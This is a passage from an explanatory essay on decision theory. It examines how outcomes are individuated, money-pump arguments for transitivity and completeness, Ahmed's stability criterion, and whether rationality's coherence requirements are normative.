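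Broome's alternative rests on how good the outcomes are. In *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, he argues that the relation "better than" satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Hᵣ can be better than M, and a person can believe that it is, even if no one could ever choose between them. But if beliefs about goodness determine which preferences are rational, then a single preference can be criticized on its own, which Humeans deny. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

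### Letting the agent's concerns decide

James Dreier, who defended decision theory as a theory of practical rationality in 1996, thinks people can discover their non-practical preferences by imagination. Maurice can ask whether he would rather stay at home than go mountaineering if staying at home weren't cowardly. His preferences fit the transitive list if he would, and are circular if he wouldn't. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Dreier adds that Maurice is irrational if he hadn't noticed the circle, or had noticed but didn't care about the relation between the options. Dreier can therefore distinguish a coherent person from an incoherent one even when they make the same three choices.

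Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, who has the same practical preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She would rather ski than stay at home, and she loves Rome even more than skiing. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. Nothing suggests that she would ever prefer home to the mountains, so she fails the test that Maurice passed, though her preferences seem just as reasonable. Dreier could reply that for Mauricette the outcome to split is Rome. The test would then be whether she would choose Rome over home if she could go without being homesick, and presumably she would.

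Mamou anticipates this reply and finds it too demanding, because people would have to check every such comparison before they could claim to be rational. Ten options would produce 3,960 non-practical pairs. But this shows only that it is hard for people to know whether they are coherent. They can be incoherent without having checked, just as they can have contradictory beliefs without having checked.

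Filipović thinks the test is too easy to pass. Herb probably prefers a Fiat when a Renault is on offer to a Volkswagen, and also to a Fiat when a Volkswagen is on offer. Adding these makes his preferences transitive, but it doesn't explain why we should consider him rational.

Mamou replies to Broome that the axioms apply only once the decision has been described, and that the description must include everything the agent cares about. For example, a textbook bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn lists only sums of money as outcomes, which assumes that the gambler takes no pleasure in the colour for its own sake. Maurice may describe his outcomes as H, R and M, or as Hᵣ, R, M and Hₘ, but he can't claim that both lists capture exactly what he cares about. His preferences are irrational if the short list is complete, but not if he needs the longer one. Gustafsson's final outcomes are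 based on the same idea.

Mamou applies this to an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 of them to one with a 1/3 chance of saving everyone and a 2/3 chance of saving no one. But when the first programme is one under which 400 people die, and the second has a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that 600 do, most prefer the second. The numbers are the same both times, so these preferences are inconsistent if people care only about how many live and die. They are not inconsistent in someone who really does care about the difference between being saved and not dying. (Researchers who reword or reorder a language model's options have to make a similar assumption.)

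A more flexible formal theory doesn't remove the need for this assumption. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of an option is the average of the desirabilities of its more specific versions, weighted by their probabilities. The desirability of home can therefore change when Maurice learns what the alternative is. Suppose the desirabilities are 4 for Hᵣ, 3 for R, 2 for M and 1 for Hₘ, and Maurice considers the two versions of home equally likely. Home then has a desirability of 2.5, which is less than Rome's and more than mountaineering's. But once he knows that the alternative is Rome, home's desirability is 4, and once he knows that it is mountaineering, home's desirability is 1. In both cases he will choose the opposite of what the average suggests. Mamou concludes that Jeffrey's theory doesn't solve the problem of description.

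Filipović objects that if the agent decides which outcomes are different, hardly anyone will turn out to be irrational. An agent whose preferences go in a circle must value some outcome differently in different comparisons, and it will usually have some reason for doing so. If every such reason counts as a concern, it also justifies describing the outcome as a different one in each comparison, which removes the circle.

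Herb's case doesn't quite establish this. Filipović says both that Herb's only objective is a higher return and that he hates buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If Herb cares only about the return, buying Fiat is the same outcome whether or not Volkswagen is on offer, since the shares he turns down don't affect the return on the shares he buys, and he is irrational by his own standards. If he also wants to avoid owning shares he hates, he has a second objective, and it is less clear that he is irrational. So the objection succeeds only if whatever moves an agent to choose counts as something it cares about.

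In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, the philosopher Adrian Piper describes Sylvester, who wants to be a dentist, to be a poet and to make a lot of money. He decides that he would be happiest as a rich dentist, but then finds himself writing poetry and neglecting his practice. Piper argues that if we always explain such behaviour by saying that his priorities have changed, they become vacuous, because anything he does will conform to them. Sylvester is deeply troubled by his behaviour and already regrets the money he won't earn. His regret is evidence that he still cares about making money.

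If the agent's concerns decide which outcomes are different, transitivity places some constraint on choice, provided there is evidence of those concerns apart from the choices being examined. Mamou acknowledges that this doesn't show every concern to be rationally acceptable. He proposes a separate theory of representation to determine which descriptions are admissible, and grants that an argument against Humeanism might succeed there. Filipović doubts that such a theory would help, because one that accepted all the agent's own descriptions would still be permissive, and one that excluded some of them would do the same job as Broome's requirements of indifference.

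### Letting rationality decide

To overrule the agent, Broome needs a way to tell which differences matter, and Filipović argues that he doesn't have one. Suppose Maurice would spend his holiday at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so if he had turned down a trip to the mountains. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred isn't, since both are unpleasant feelings about a rejected alternative. To separate the two, Broome would need a list of the feelings that rationality allows. If feeling silly isn't a justifier, Maurice can ask what he gains by ignoring something that matters to him. Filipović thinks appealing to goodness would be circular, because we can't tell whether feeling silly makes the holiday worse until we know whether Maurice may rationally treat it as a difference.

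The charge of circularity seems too strong. Feeling silly makes a holiday less enjoyable, so the holiday can be worse for Maurice even if his feeling is unreasonable. Broome himself says that a person's tastes help determine what is good for them. Filipović also notes that Broome refuses to split an outcome when a comparison only brings different considerations to mind and leaves the outcome no better or worse. This suggests that Herb's hatred changes the outcome if it would spoil his ownership of the shares, but not if it is only a passing reaction to seeing the two names together. The resulting requirement permits a great deal, but it rules out cyclic preferences that come only from shifts of attention.

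It is also partly about what is good, and an agent may not see why that should govern its choices. José Luis Bermúdez has a further worry about decision theories that concern which outcomes are better. According to a review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*, he argues that they can't guide action, because people can't use the betterness relation in their practical reasoning.

### What choices alone can show

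Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or values. Acts of choosing can't contradict each other the way statements can. In Sen's example, which Mamou retells, a host offers a guest two desserts and keeps whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and the orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one, so the choices form a cycle.

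If we describe each outcome by what both people eat, there are six outcomes. For example, taking the big apple leaves the host an orange in one choice and a small apple in another. No outcome occurs in more than one choice, so the preferences don't form a circle. We would get the same six outcomes by labelling each dessert with its rejected alternative. Those labels looked like a trick in Herb's case, but here they record who gets which piece of fruit, which a guest can reasonably care about.

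A rule against labelling outcomes by the rejected alternative would therefore classify a considerate guest as incoherent. But if we always allowed such labels, we would also have to count as coherent a guest who didn't care about the host and had lost track of which fruit was nicer. Both guests would make the same choices. To tell them apart, we would need further information, such as whether the cycle in their choices disappears when the host has a second big apple in the kitchen. Even this test assumes that politeness is the only thing that could matter to the guest.

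### Redescribing gambles

The same issue arises for independence. In the version of Allais's problem described earlier, people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a separate outcome, with utility d. Give $2,400 a utility of 100, $2,500 a utility of 104, and simply winning nothing a utility of 0. The second preference makes sense, because 0.33 × 104 = 34.32 and 0.34 × 100 = 34. The first requires

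100 > 0.33 × 104 + 0.66 × 100 + 0.01d,

so d must be below −32. The person must dislike the regret about a third as much as they value $2,400.

If d is −40 however small the chance of nothing, further choices can show that this description is wrong. The person should refuse the gamble when that chance is 1%, and accept it when the chance is 0.9% and the remaining 0.1% goes to the $2,400 prize. But if the regret may be different for every gamble, each new choice can have its own value of d, and no choice tests the value used for another.

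Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) deals with people who care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst prize or how widely its prizes vary. We could protect independence by counting these features as part of the prizes, so that $2,400 from a gamble that might pay nothing would be a different prize from $2,400 for certain. But every gamble might then have prizes that no other gamble has. Because independence applies to lotteries that share a prize, it would cover only lotteries that nobody could offer, and the preferences it restricted would be non-practical, as Maurice's were. Buchak instead leaves the prizes as they are and gives up independence by changing the rule for weighing them.

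In a 2021 paper, Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin found that redescriptions of this kind often save an axiom trivially, leave part of the case unexplained, and have no connection to any wider theory. They argued that principles about which outcomes to distinguish, like Broome's, don't fix these defects, but that it would help to develop the new description into a theory with uses beyond the original case. A penalty for regret is a small step in that direction only if it stays fixed from one gamble to the next.

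### What each answer gives up

Filipović treats staying at home as a single outcome, whatever Maurice turned down. On this view, Maurice's preferences are intransitive but rational, and rationality requires transitivity only in some domains. To avoid going in circles, Maurice could take the first option he finds acceptable, a procedure Herbert Simon called satisficing. Following the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, Filipović suggests judging such procedures by how well they perform in a given environment.

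If some agents are exempt from transitivity, coherence no longer binds every agent, and people can still disagree about which differences matter. Filipović exempts people who rank options by two or more characteristics that matter only in certain comparisons. But he also imagines a version of Herb who expects Italian shares to do worse than German ones because of the Second World War, and he says that splitting an outcome for this reason would be too permissive. The same reason seems to work equally well for exempting Herb from transitivity. To deny Herb the exemption, Filipović would have to say that Herb's way of choosing performs badly, and Herb may not accept the standard used to judge performance.

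Broome keeps a requirement that applies to everyone and forbids something, but the requirement is substantive. He therefore has to reject the premise that substantive requirements lack authority over agents who don't share the values behind them, and explain why Herb should care that his hatred of Fiat is not a justifier.

Mamou and Dreier can reject the premise that a thin requirement has no content. Every pattern of choice satisfies transitivity under some description, but that description may depend on differences the agent doesn't care about. The drawback is that what transitivity forbids varies from one agent to another, and an observer can't tell from choices alone who has violated it. If Maurice stopped minding cowardice and nothing else about the alternatives mattered to him, his three previously coherent choices would become incoherent.

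## Arguments from sequences of choices that defeat themselves

If money-pump arguments work, the requirement behind them has content, because some patterns of preference lead to a loss and others don't. It also seems to have authority, because the agent itself would rather not lose the money. The cases about holidays and shares did not yield a requirement like this.

### A pump for circular preferences

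Alice, like the academic with the three contracts, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a few cents make no difference to any of these preferences. She starts with A, and a trader offers her the dean's three swaps (C for A, then B for C, then A for B) at a cent each. If she treats each offer as the only one she will ever get, she accepts all three and ends up with A again, three cents poorer (A − 3¢).

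Alice avoids ending up with A − 3¢ if she knows the whole sequence in advance and a refusal ends it. At the last offer, she would swap B − 2¢ for A − 3¢. Accepting B therefore leads to A − 3¢, while refusing it means keeping C − 1¢, which she prefers. So she would refuse B, which makes it safe to accept C at the start and pay a cent for something she likes better than what she had. Decision theorists call this reasoning, from the last choice back to the first, backward induction.

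A trader who comes back after a refusal can still exploit Alice. Arif Ahmed's *Rational choice* describes a version of this argument, due to Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the trader visits on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Each morning he offers Alice the next swap in the circle for a cent, whatever she is holding. She knows he will do this, and she cares only about what she holds on Wednesday afternoon.

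| Morning | Alice holds | Outcome if she accepts | Outcome if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | B − 2¢ | A − 3¢ | B − 2¢ | accept |
| Wednesday | C − 1¢ | B − 2¢ | C − 1¢ | accept |
| Wednesday | A | C − 1¢ | A | accept |
| Tuesday | C − 1¢ | A − 3¢ | B − 2¢ | accept |
| Tuesday | A | B − 2¢ | C − 1¢ | accept |
| Monday | A | A − 3¢ | B − 2¢ | accept |

Alice accepts on all three mornings, knowing that she will end up with A − 3¢. If she had refused each time, she would have ended up with A.

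The table's weak point, which Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*, is its assumption that Alice expects to choose rationally on every later morning, including mornings she could reach only by making a mistake. Suppose she thinks that if she accepted on Monday she would refuse on the other two days and end up with C − 1¢. Refusing on Monday leads to B − 2¢, which she prefers, so she refuses. The odd refusals she predicted would come only after a mistake, and someone who has made one mistake need not assume that she will choose rationally afterwards.

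In Gustafsson's solution, the trader asks for the money first. He offers to let Alice keep A and to make no more offers if she pays him a cent. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A at no charge, and if she refuses that too, C for A at no charge. She would accept C at the last offer, so when he offers B, her real choice is between B and C, and she would take B. Her real choice at the start is therefore between A − 1¢ and B, and she prefers A − 1¢. She pays a cent to keep A, which she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

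Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, so Alice never has to assume that she will choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose she could refuse to pay the cent and then refuse B without making a mistake. She would still be rational when the trader offered C, so she would take it. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B would have been a mistake. If she could refuse to pay without making a mistake, she would therefore take B. But she prefers A − 1¢ to B, so refusing to pay would also be a mistake. If adding the same small sum to both options never changes her preference between them, the trader can add earlier rounds and charge her more than a million dollars.

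### What the pump assumes

The argument that Alice's preferences are irrational needs several premises:

1. She knows every offer in advance. Otherwise her loss might show only that the trader knew more than she did.
2. She uses backward induction, at least at points she can reach without a mistake.
3. What it is rational for her to choose depends only on what she can still reach, and not on what she has turned down.
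4. Whenever she prefers one thing to another, there is some small price she would pay for it.
5. A is the same outcome whether she has kept it or bought it back, apart from the money, and she cares only about what she ends up with.
6. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, and preferences that would force someone to do so in any possible situation are irrational in every situation.

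The last premise makes it irrelevant whether Alice will ever meet such a trader. Gustafsson's reason is that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situation they happen to be in.

He is careful to say "pay for what one could have kept" rather than "end up with less than one could have had", because missing a sure gain isn't enough to show that Alice is irrational. Suppose a trader keeps raising the sum he will give her, without limit, but takes it all back and charges her extra if she never tells him to stop. Whenever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later. Anyone who always prefers more money would be in the same position, and that preference is not irrational.

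The premise about looking only ahead has attracted the most resistance, because Alice could decide on Monday to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. She would then keep A on Wednesday while preferring C. Choosing against her preference looks irrational in itself. If she instead changes her preferences, Gustafsson says that the argument succeeds even though the money pump fails, because she had to give up her cyclic preferences to keep her money.

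### A pump for gaps

Sticking to a plan is much easier for an agent with a preferential gap. Let A be the Fabergé egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the wedding album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B. It can keep A or move on to a choice between B and A−. It may move on because it doesn't prefer A to B, and it may then take A− because it doesn't prefer B to A−. If it does both, it has paid a dollar to keep its egg.

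This pump is not forcing. Alice's preferences left her only one option at each step, but the egg owner's preferences permit keeping A at the start and also permit taking B later. The trader may just swap an album for an egg.

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, proposes a policy that removes even the risk. Under it, the agent never chooses an option if it has already turned down one it strictly prefers. An agent that has turned down A will then take B and not A−. Since it doesn't prefer A− to B, taking B doesn't go against its preferences.

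Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and uses backward induction. Suppose the policy did require this, by ruling out X because X is worse than A and leaving only Y, which is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. Every option ahead would be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

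John Wentworth earlier suggested trading only for something strictly better, a rule that also avoids losing the dollar. But it fails if the later choice is between the album and the egg with an extra dollar. The agent never swaps the egg for the album, so it never gets the chance to swap the album for the egg and the extra dollar.

Gustafsson has a pump for gaps that does force the agent. It needs a gap that neither one dollar nor two dollars will settle. The agent starts with the egg, and the trader makes up to four offers, each of which ends the trading if the agent accepts:

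1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The agent might accept or refuse the last offer, since it has no preference. So if it refuses the free swap for the album, it risks ending up with the album less $1, and at best it gets the egg, which it doesn't prefer to the album. Gustafsson argues that it should avoid a risk that has no compensating advantage, so it would take the album. When the trader asks for $2, the agent is in effect choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and might take either. Refusing to pay $1 at the start therefore risks a loss of $2 and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg less $1, so the agent pays the $1.

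Thornley's policy also stops this pump. An agent that has refused to pay $1 won't pay $2, and one that has refused the album won't take it later at a cost of $1. The agent therefore ends up with the egg or the album and loses no money.

The dispute is about whether the agent may take account of what it has passed up. In a forum comment on a similar proposal, Gustafsson says that when the agent faces A− and B, neither is better than the other, and even if it remembers that it could have had A, this gives it no reason to rule out A−. This seems right, but the agent doesn't need a reason to avoid A−. Because of its gap between the two, it can take B every time without breaking any requirement at that point.

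Gustafsson's rule of caution applies even to an agent that is certain it will take B. He reasons that moving on from A and then taking A− is an irrational pair of choices, so at least one of the two must be irrational. Taking A− can't be, because A is no longer available by then, so moving on must be. Whether moving on is irrational also can't depend on what the agent does later, so it is irrational even for an agent that then takes B. That is hard to believe of someone who swapped an egg (A) for an album (B), exactly as they expected to, and lost nothing. If they did nothing irrational, one of the premises is false, and Thornley rejects the premise that an option that is no longer available can't make a choice irrational.

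Much of the case for expected utility depends on completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that Gustafsson uses it in arguing for transitivity, independence and continuity. His arguments against cycles and for a weaker form of independence don't need it. For continuity, he claims only a near money pump.

### Whether the gaps make any difference

Petersen (2023) formalises the defence of gaps in preferences in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He proposes a rule for choosing over time and proves that agents with incomplete preferences that follow it are safe from money pumps, however large or complicated the decision tree.

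Wentworth and David Lorell had argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that gaps do lead to losses. They treat an agent with gaps as a group of subagents, each with complete preferences. The subagents can do better by making contracts with each other, and these contracts fill the gaps. They infer that an agent with incomplete preferences will tend to commit itself in advance, or modify itself, until its preferences are complete. In a comment on the post, Thornley objects that they consider only one decision rule, under which any subagent can veto a trade. That rule does lead to losses, as in the case of the egg with the extra dollar, but other rules don't. Petersen's result supports him, because an agent gains nothing by committing itself if no other course of action would predictably leave it better off by its own preferences.

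Another worry is that a policy for avoiding losses itself fills the gaps in an agent's preferences, a process that participants in this debate call trammelling. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that Petersen's proposal just makes all the trammelling happen at the start. The worry has some merit, because in the simple tree an agent that follows Thornley's policy ends up with A or B but never A−, and so does an agent that is indifferent between A and B.

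If the two agents face a choice between A− and B without ever having had A, the indifferent agent takes B, while the agent with the gap may take either. No complete and transitive preferences could produce both of the second agent's patterns of choice, because A and A− would each have to tie with B, and so with each other. But under the policy, an agent that has ever turned down an egg must from then on choose the album over the egg less a dollar. After enough offers, it may behave much as if it were indifferent between eggs and albums. How much the gap still affects its choices depends on when one decision problem ends and the next begins, which the agent's preferences don't determine.

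Preference gaps also cause problems when there is no trader. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* describes Mira, who likes both marbles and matchsticks. She has a gap between keeping what she owns and gaining four of either kind while losing two of the other. These changes in her holdings can be written as (4, −2) and (−2, 4), with matchsticks first. She values each kind in proportion to its number and is neutral about risk, so a fair gamble in one kind alone is worth nothing to her.

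Suppose Mira can roll a four-sided die with the prizes (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4). The roll gives her an even chance of a fair gamble in matchsticks or a fair gamble in marbles, so by independence she is indifferent between the roll and what she has. If we add four marbles to the second prize and four matchsticks to the last, they become (−4, 4) and (4, −4), and she should prefer the improved roll to what she has. The prizes (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in marbles and average (4, −2), while (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks and average (−2, 4). The improved roll is therefore worth the same to her as a coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4). So Mira must prefer the coin toss to what she has, although she doesn't prefer either of its prizes to what she has.

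She can accept this strange preference, give up independence, or close the gap in her preferences. Lederman develops a theory without independence. Whichever she chooses, nobody has used her as a money pump. The principles that conflict in her case are about how to value gambles, and someone who rejects one of them has lost nothing.

### Choices that frustrate the chooser

Ahmed wants a definition of rationality that has authority over people, in the sense that someone is irrational exactly when they could be argued out of their choices by their own standards. He then asks how much such a definition would constrain what people choose.

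Let T be a decision tree without chance, and T* the set of all the outcomes it could lead to. C gives the options that the agent might take from any menu or at any point in a tree. C*(T) is the set of outcomes the agent might reach by making its own choices all the way through T. Ahmed's stability definition says that the agent's choices are rational if and only if, for every tree T,

C*(T) ⊆ C(T*).

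No sequence of choices could lead the agent to an outcome it would not have chosen from all those available at the start.

Suppose you always take the larger of two amounts of wine, but would choose exactly one glass if you could pick any amount. At a party the host offers you a glass and, if you accept, a second. You could end up with no glasses, one or two, and of these you would choose one. But once you have accepted the first glass, you are choosing between one and two, so you take two. You will therefore end up with none or two, even though you wanted one. If you could foresee this and the host offered beforehand to limit you to one glass, you would accept, even though nothing would prevent you from stopping at one without the limit.

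You preferred two to one, one to none, and two to none, so your preferences between pairs were transitive. They were self-defeating because they don't fit the choice you make when all three options are available.

Whether circular preferences do the same depends on what the agent would choose from all the options at once. Suppose an agent chooses a over b, b over c and c over a. If it would choose only a from all three, it can be prevented from getting a by having to decide first between the menus {a, c} and {b, c}, because it would take c from one and b from the other. If it would accept either a or b from all three, it can get one of them in any decision tree. However the tree divides up the options, some branch contains b, and the agent takes a or b from {b}, {a, b}, {b, c} or all three. Ahmed proves that such an agent can always choose its branches so that it ends up with something it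 would have accepted at the start.

Stability is therefore a weak constraint, but it does rule out some cases. There are eight patterns of strict preference over three options, and for each the agent might find any of seven combinations of options acceptable from the full menu, which makes 56 possibilities. Stability forbids 24 of them. In 18, like the wine drinker's, one option beats both of the others but isn't acceptable when all three are available. In the other six, the preferences are circular and the agent accepts only one option. Stability allows the remaining 32 possibilities, whereas the usual theory, in which the agent always takes whatever it ranks highest, allows only six of the 56.

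The wine drinker violates a condition called γ, which Ahmed keeps. If you choose apples over bananas and apples over cherries, γ requires you to be willing to choose apples from all three. Ahmed drops three more familiar conditions:

- *α.* An option that is acceptable on a large menu is acceptable on any smaller menu that includes it. The agent that accepts a or b from all three violates α, because it rejects b once c has gone.
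- *β.* If two options are both acceptable on a small menu, then on a larger one either both are acceptable or neither is. Suppose you may do nothing, or let a falling building crush your arms and save one child, or do the same and save two. Many people think that doing nothing is permissible, that saving one is permissible if you can't save both, but that saving only one is wrong if you can. Those judgements violate β.
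- *Transitivity.* Some circular preferences are stable, as the case of a, b and c shows.

Ahmed argues that Alice can use this freedom to avoid the trader. Of all the outcomes possible over the three mornings, she finds A, C − 1¢ and B − 2¢ acceptable, but not A − 3¢. She refuses to trade on Monday because refusing guarantees that she won't end up with A − 3¢. If she used backward induction, she would accept the trade, because she would compare only the two outcomes she would actually reach, one by accepting and one by refusing. Ahmed thinks she should instead ask which outcomes are acceptable given all those still possible. The two methods agree for anyone who satisfies α and β, so some of backward induction's appeal may come from cases where the difference doesn't matter.

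Gustafsson calls Alice's method self-regulation, and replies that his proof about paying the cent still applies to her. He also describes a pump designed for this method, in which Alice holds a ticket that gives her an equal chance of A, B or C. The trader offers to leave her alone for one cent. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer to swap what she drew for the option she prefers to it, for two cents. She would accept the swap whatever she drew, which would leave her with equal chances of A, B and C, less two cents. So she pays the one cent, though she could have kept the ticket for free.

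This argument assumes that Alice would rather have the plain ticket than the ticket with the swaps, because the chances are the same and the swaps cost money. But she has a reason to prefer the ticket with the swaps, because whichever prize she draws, the swap gives her something she likes better, even after she has paid.

Stability is harder for the agent with the egg and the album to satisfy. Suppose one room offers the egg, or the album less a dollar, and another offers the album, or the egg less a dollar. Offered all four options together, the agent would accept only the egg or the album at full value. But its gaps permit either option in either room, so it might lose a dollar whichever room it enters. Thornley's policy would prevent this, because an agent that has passed up the album won't take the album less a dollar. But Ahmed's definition can't represent this policy, because C selects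 the same options from a menu no matter how the agent arrived at it.

When Ahmed extends the definition to cover chance, something close to independence becomes a requirement. The people in Allais's problem violate it. Of 100 tickets, 66 pay the same whatever the person chooses, which is $2,400 each in the first version of the problem and nothing in the second. For the other 34, the person can have $2,400 for certain or a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 and one pays nothing. These people choose the certain $2,400 in the first version and the gamble in the second. But if they choose only after learning that their ticket is one of the 34, they face the same choice in both versions. Taking the $2,400 gives them the prospect they would have rejected at the start of the second version, and taking the gamble gives them the prospect they would have rejected at the start of the first. Ahmed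 finds it odd that such an unobvious principle is required when transitivity is not.

### When the path matters

Alice's three cents are a loss only if buying A back on Wednesday is no better for her than having kept it. If she wanted to own each thing for a day, like Hubin's bather at the spa, she got the variety she wanted for her three cents.

She might instead care about the path in a way that saves her money. If she hates paying for what she could have kept, then paying the trader to go away leaves her with A, but a cent poorer and feeling foolish, and she may prefer B to that. If the feeling is too weak to reverse her preference, the money pump still works.

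Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to mind being money-pumped for its own sake. Once Alice can no longer get A, the fact that she could have had it is a sunk cost. When the trader asks for his cent at the start, she can still get A, but she can predict that her preferences won't let her keep it for free, so she should count it as already lost. Gustafsson therefore treats paying for A as the same outcome whether or not she could have kept it for free. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally care about, which a purely formal theory would not do.

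So the money pump still faces the dilemma. If outcomes can be distinguished without limit, each can occur in only one decision tree, and the trader can't rearrange them into the sequence he needs. Gustafsson's restriction makes that sequence possible again, but the requirement then presupposes a view about which differences matter. Only an agent that cares about nothing except its final holdings loses by its own standard without anyone else telling it what to value.

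Ahmed's definition leaves some room for the path to matter. He imagines a committee that doesn't care about fairness, wants any one of three suitable candidates, and has to choose by elimination. It rejects the candidate whose name comes last in the alphabet, then picks at random from the other two. The economist Peter Hammond holds that the outcomes an agent permits should be the same however a decision tree arranges the choices. He would call the committee irrational, because it would have accepted any of the three in a single choice. Ahmed requires only that the committee never appoint someone unacceptable.

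If it did care, fairness would have to be part of the outcome, and so would the manners of the guest at the party. Suppose she dislikes refusing a drink from her host, so that "one glass, having refused another" is a different outcome from "one glass, with no more on offer". She wants the second outcome, which the party doesn't provide. If she prefers both two glasses and none to refusing, her choices don't frustrate her preferences, and the host's offer to limit her to one glass gives her an outcome she couldn't get before. A guest who made the same choices at the party but didn't mind refusing would be irrational on Ahmed's definition.

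## Whether an agent ought to be coherent

Suppose the academic with the three contracts cares only about pay and rank, so their preferences are circular by their own standards. This doesn't settle whether they ought to change those preferences, or how.

### Which preference to give up

The academic prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reversing any one of these preferences breaks the circle.

| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking |
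|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Each repair puts a different contract first, so learning only that the preferences are incoherent doesn't help an academic decide which contract to sign. The academic could also restore coherence by reversing two preferences, which would give one of the other three strict rankings, or by becoming indifferent between all three contracts.

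Philosophers call a requirement wide-scope if it forbids a combination of attitudes but leaves open which of them to change. A requirement is narrow-scope if having some attitudes means that one must have another. If transitivity has narrow scope, then anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. If it has wide scope, they may instead give up one of the first two preferences.

Heinzelmann's *Rationality is not coherence* illustrates wide scope with a requirement that Broome calls Enkrasia. Roughly, it requires people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do, if they believe it is up to them. A dieter who believes she ought to skip dessert, but intends to eat it, violates Enkrasia. She can comply either by deciding to skip dessert or by ceasing to believe that she ought to. If she drops the belief because the dessert looks delicious, she satisfies Enkrasia as fully as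 if she had decided to skip it.

Narrow-scope requirements seem to give clearer instructions. But if transitivity has narrow scope, it makes three demands on the academic:

- Given A over B and B over C, prefer A to C.
- Given B over C and C over A, prefer B to A.
- Given C over A and A over B, prefer C to B.

An academic who obeyed all three at once would prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, which is the same circle in the opposite direction. Obeying only one would break the circle, but the requirement does not determine which one.

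Narrow-scope requirements can also demand what someone has no reason to do. Suppose a man intends to kill his neighbour and believes that he must buy poison to do it. Under a narrow-scope requirement to take the means to one's ends, he must intend to buy poison. If people always have a reason to do what rationality requires, he has given himself a reason to buy poison just by deciding to kill. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The wide-scope version avoids it, because the man can comply by giving up his intention to kill.

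### Whether there is any reason to comply

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argued that there may be no reason to be coherent as such. He doesn't think we can avoid bootstrapping by giving every requirement wide scope. The dieter can reason from her belief that she ought to skip dessert to an intention to skip it, but she can't reason from her intention to eat the cake to the conclusion that nothing is wrong with eating it. Kolodny infers that some requirements have narrow scope. If there were always a reason to comply with those, people could create reasons just by forming beliefs.

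It is also unclear what reason people have to be coherent. In *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, Daoust (2023) summarises Kolodny's objection that people can satisfy every requirement of coherence while being entirely wrong or unreasonable. A man who carries out a murder efficiently is one example. Coherence is often useful, but that gives people a reason to be coherent only when it is useful.

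Kolodny adds that coherence requirements seem to play no part in deliberation. The academic weighs pay against prestige, and it would be strange to count "my preferences would then be transitive" as a further point in favour of the assistant professorship, especially since the same point favours the other two contracts.

Kolodny still has to explain why incoherence seems to be a failing. The blog post *A Paradox for Subjective Rationality* (2006) states the two requirements that he treats as the core of rationality. People must have an attitude if they believe they have conclusive reason to have it, and must not have it if they believe they lack sufficient reason. Someone who believes she has conclusive reason to skip dessert will feel that she ought to skip it. According to Kolodny, she feels the apparent force of that reason, not the force of a separate requirement to be rational. If her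 belief is false, there may be no reason for her to skip dessert, although an onlooker can still point out that, as far as she can see, she has one.

Kolodny calls this the Transparency Account. Way observes in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality* that rationality then seems not to be normative in the way morality and prudence are. He contrasts these with etiquette and freemasonry, which have rules that people may have no reason to follow. Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that Kolodny's account doesn't explain why rationality seems normative.

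The core requirements provide little support for transitivity. If the academic believes there is conclusive reason to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, then satisfying the requirements means having circular preferences. Kolodny could criticise those preferences only by finding a mistake in the academic's beliefs about reasons.

The core requirements may also conflict with each other. *A Paradox for Subjective Rationality* imagines someone who believes she has conclusive reason to do what she believes she lacks sufficient reason to do. This could happen if, for example, a demon had made her beliefs unreliable and someone had told her so. She would then violate one requirement by acting and another by not acting. This conflict doesn't give anyone a reason to be rational. If anything, requirements that nobody could satisfy together are unlikely to have authority over everyone.

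Broome thinks rationality is normative, but he says in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) that he can't prove it. *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* argues more confidently that anyone who treats reasons as basic, rather than trying to derive them from facts about rationality, should accept that some of them are reasons to be rational.

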